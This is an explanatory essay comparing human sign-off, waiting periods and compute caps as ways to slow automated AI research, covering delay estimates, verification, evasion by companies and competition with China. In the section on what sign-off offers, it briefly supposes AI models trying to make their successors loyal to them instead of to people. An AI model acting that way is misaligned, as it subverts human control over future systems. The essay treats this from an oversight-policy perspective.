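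The estimates for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous, since Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day estimates assume the wait stays in force throughout the acceleration. All four estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

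The cap would also start in January 2027. Larsen and Dean describe the one-year figure as a rough estimate, and say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. Their figure also refers to a different event from the others, so it does not show that the cap is exactly six times as strong as the longer wait.

A crude calculation without the simulation gives a delay of similar size. If the share of a company's computing power used for research falls from 64% to 15%, the company has less than a quarter of its former research computing power. Returning to the former level takes about 16 months if its total computing power triples every year, or about 25 months if it doubles. This ignores how much better researchers might use scarce chips, and the 64% comes from a hypothetical company, but a delay of a year or so is at least plausible.

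Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same AI Futures Project simulation to study a later milestone, artificial superintelligence (ASI). A 14-day wait delayed ASI by 37 days. They argue that Amodei's proposal would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for, because companies would spend the wait using a model only slightly behind the new one. Because the simulation is the same, their results do not independently support the AI Futures Project's figures.

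The comparison would change if computing power were the only input to the experiments that produce better algorithms, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes. In this theory, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. The theory rules out an explosion driven by software alone, which the paper describes as contestable. If the theory is right, limits on computing power would work well. It would hardly matter which AI model helps with the research, so a waiting period would delay progress very little. Sign-off would slow research only by leaving chips idle.

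The two rules also slow research at different times. A fixed cap takes effect at once. The AI Futures Project sees this as a drawback because most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have that time later, when the risks are greater and the models could do more to help with safety research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and describes combining them as ideal. If one is much more feasible, the post recommends that supporters push for that one, because the difference between them is small.

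### Where sign-off fits in

These estimates are all for waiting periods and caps, and the AI Futures Project's list of ways to slow AI research does not include human approval. The effect of a sign-off rule therefore has to be inferred from how it changes the work. Larsen and Dean argue that a proposal slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as computing power or labour, or makes companies use their inputs less efficiently. A sign-off rule meets that condition if it requires careful review, but not if it requires only a signature.

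A sign-off rule with a minimum review time works as a waiting period of at least that length. Lifland estimates that each day of waiting delays full automation of AI research by up to a day and automation of white-collar work by about two days. If a person had to review every new model for at least 14 days before agents could use it in research, the delay should therefore be at least two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. With no minimum, the approver can sign within the hour, so the rule doesn't guarantee any delay.

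A two-week review also delays a company less if it keeps working with its old model. In the earlier example, all research stopped during the review, which added 23% to a 60-day development cycle. If research continued at half speed, the review would add about 12%.

How much sign-off slows research depends heavily on which step needs approval. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Anthropic's other research continues, so Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. By the same reasoning, a six-week review before a large training run would barely slow research overall, while a six-week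 review before agents may use a new model would slow it by several weeks. The review of the training run might still improve safety more if it led the company to fix something before the run began.

Requiring approval for each experiment is closer to a compute cap than to a waiting period. When the invented company had too few reviewers, only a fifth of its experiments could go ahead, much like cutting the share of its computing power used for research from 64% to 13%. But the company can remove this limit by telling its reviewers to hurry. A cap would also require it to find another use for the chips, such as serving customers or safety research, whereas a review queue might leave them idle.

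### What an inspector would have to check

Under a sign-off rule, an inspector can quickly confirm that each step has a recorded name and time, and that work began after the sign-off. Checking whether the person who signed understood the request requires something like a comprehension audit.

A waiting period is easier to check than sign-off because part of it is a date. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how one might work. A company saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Before using a checkpoint for anything other than safety testing, the company would file a hash of it with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, so the auditor can later confirm which version the company used without ever holding a copy. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to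 90.

The inspector would still have to settle two harder questions, one of which is whether the rule covers the model. In annawang's scheme, the rule covers an entire family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and a developer that wrongly denied this would face a penalty. But someone would have to decide how much more capable a checkpoint must be to count as "substantially" more capable.

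An inspector would also have to check whether anyone used the model too early, which requires access to the company's records. Amodei's version makes this harder because it forbids only research that improves future models, so an auditor would have to decide whether an agent's work was research of that kind. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with practice. A ban on all use except safety testing would leave fewer borderline cases, but it would also prevent the new model from being used for ordinary office work unrelated to AI research.

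One advantage of compute caps is that chips can be counted. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists several reasons why computing power suits inspection, including that inspectors can measure it and that only a few companies have enough to matter. Larsen and Dean propose that a company log every job on its chips, recording the person responsible, the type of chip and the hours used. The company would then classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them.

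Here too, counting is easier than deciding which jobs to count. An experiment may make a model both safer and more capable, and Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. They would count any job with some positive effect on capabilities, which leaves less room for argument but also puts some safety research under the cap.

The proposal's website, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), adds that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means six percentage points of total computing power, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allows. That is a large error, but nobody can yet put a comparable figure on how much of an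 approver's understanding is missing.

### Complying on paper

Companies can formally comply with any of the three rules while avoiding most of the delay. Under a sign-off rule, they can choose agreeable approvers and give them little time to review. Boeing's example suggests that a company under pressure might do this.

A company could get around a waiting period by giving its researchers a series of slightly better models and claiming that none was significantly better than the last. It could also start the waiting period with an unfinished version and keep training it. Annawang's scheme addresses both problems by comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait and by applying each wait to an exact set of weights. It would be harder to stop a company from learning something useful for its next model during what it calls safety testing.

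The most obvious way to evade a cap on compute for capabilities research is to label that research as something else. A company could also buy training data that another firm generated on that firm's own chips, or train its models on records of customers' use. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. For safety research, it suggests requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay for the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid publishing them, which might make that research less useful.

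Dean and Larsen note that some misreporting could happen without deliberate deception, or without the company's leaders knowing. They want the figures to appear in financial disclosures or in reports with similar legal liability, to give chief executives and boards a strong reason to check them first. This is a kind of sign-off, and probably a stronger one than a signature on an experiment, because an auditor can compare what the executive signed with the logs.

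### Rivals at home and in China

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's essay was published, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw "zero chance" of a slowdown and said that Elon Musk, for one, would never agree.

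That was too pessimistic, since Anthropic has now accepted two delays that no law required. But both are short, and outsiders have questioned the company's motives before. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's call in June for the industry to slow down came days after it reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that although Anthropic hopes to lead the industry and pull other companies towards safer practices, its efforts to stay in front also push them to race.

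A law that covered every US company would remove much of this problem if each could trust the others to comply. Audited figures on computing power would help, because a company could see that its rivals were also under the cap. Rivals could learn much less from sign-off records. Two companies might both report that people had approved all their experiments, even if one spent an hour reviewing each experiment and the other spent a minute. The careful company would fall behind without being able to prove that the other was cheating. Companies would probably find a sign-off rule the easiest of the three to accept, but partly because complying could take them almost no time.

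No US law would bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American algorithms and the outputs of American models. If that is right, the two-to-five-month delay from Amodei's waiting period would fit within the lead, while a year's delay from a cap could use up the whole lead. The comparison is rough, since US companies would still make some progress under a cap and Chinese companies would have less to copy. A delay of a few hours or days from sign-off would make no visible difference.

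In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is less worried, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so it could speed up again if it had to. Parrack notes that this might fail if China pooled its chips while US companies kept competing with one another, if export controls stopped working, or if the US lost its lead before noticing.

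Lifland accepts that the lead allows some slowing but thinks it is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an agreement with China. The United States and China would then have to check each other's compliance, and neither has much reason to trust a signature from the other's laboratories. Chips and data centres are easier to inspect than sign-offs, though even that might require special equipment.

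### What sign-off offers besides delay

A sign-off rule requires someone to decide whether to go ahead, which gives a company or a regulator a point at which to stop. Waiting periods and compute caps let work proceed without that decision. A waiting period expires even if the model has failed every safety test, and a compute cap allows a dangerous experiment if it is small enough.

The AI Futures Project says that if a company caught its models trying to make their successor loyal to them instead of to people, withdrawing those models would be more useful than slowing everything down. The group would like companies to put a particular person in charge of responding to such evidence, with the power to take models out of use. A named approver for new models could also have this job.

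Sign-off also records who was responsible, whereas a waiting period records only dates and a compute limit records only chip hours. The approver has a reason to keep up with current research, and in an emergency a company would need people who already understand it, because nobody would have weeks to catch up.

Sign-off and a waiting period would work well together. A 60-day wait does nothing for safety if nobody examines the model during it, and a reviewer with no guaranteed time may have to decide in an afternoon. If the law required both, reviewers would have time to run tests and the approver would have to decide at the end of the wait. Amodei's plan comes close to this, because it would also let the government block a training run or a model's internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes, because the science of risk assessment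 cannot yet settle such questions.

### The case against slowing

The US think tank IFP says a slowdown could postpone benefits such as faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. It argues that nobody should take a decision to slow AI lightly. Under its proposal, analysts would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds, and companies would shift resources elsewhere only if research crossed one. Amodei wants to slow AI down but not stop or pause it altogether, citing both its benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first.

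A delay may also leave people worse off when it ends. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) raises this objection to a full pause, because chips and ideas could pile up during it and make later progress faster. Leicht is more sympathetic to adjusting the pace of development, but complains that no one has agreed what this means in practice, so supporters promise benefits that might never come and opponents attack plans that nobody has made.

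An economic model suggests that companies could get much of the safety without the delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the lab moves more computing power from customers to safety research early on, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered these figures by at most one more percentage point.

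Those figures depend on how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody knows. A 51% chance of catastrophe would also be a poor result by any normal standard, and Lifland would reply that more time is needed. But Gan's model shows that slowing research and making it safer are separate choices. A sign-off rule can blur that distinction if it also covers safety experiments, because the work meant to reduce the risk is then delayed in the same queue.

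Opponents who doubt that full automation is close have the least reason to object to a waiting period, because if they are right, a model a few months old will be nearly as useful as the newest one. Careful approval of every experiment, however, would take up researchers' time whether or not AI research accelerated.
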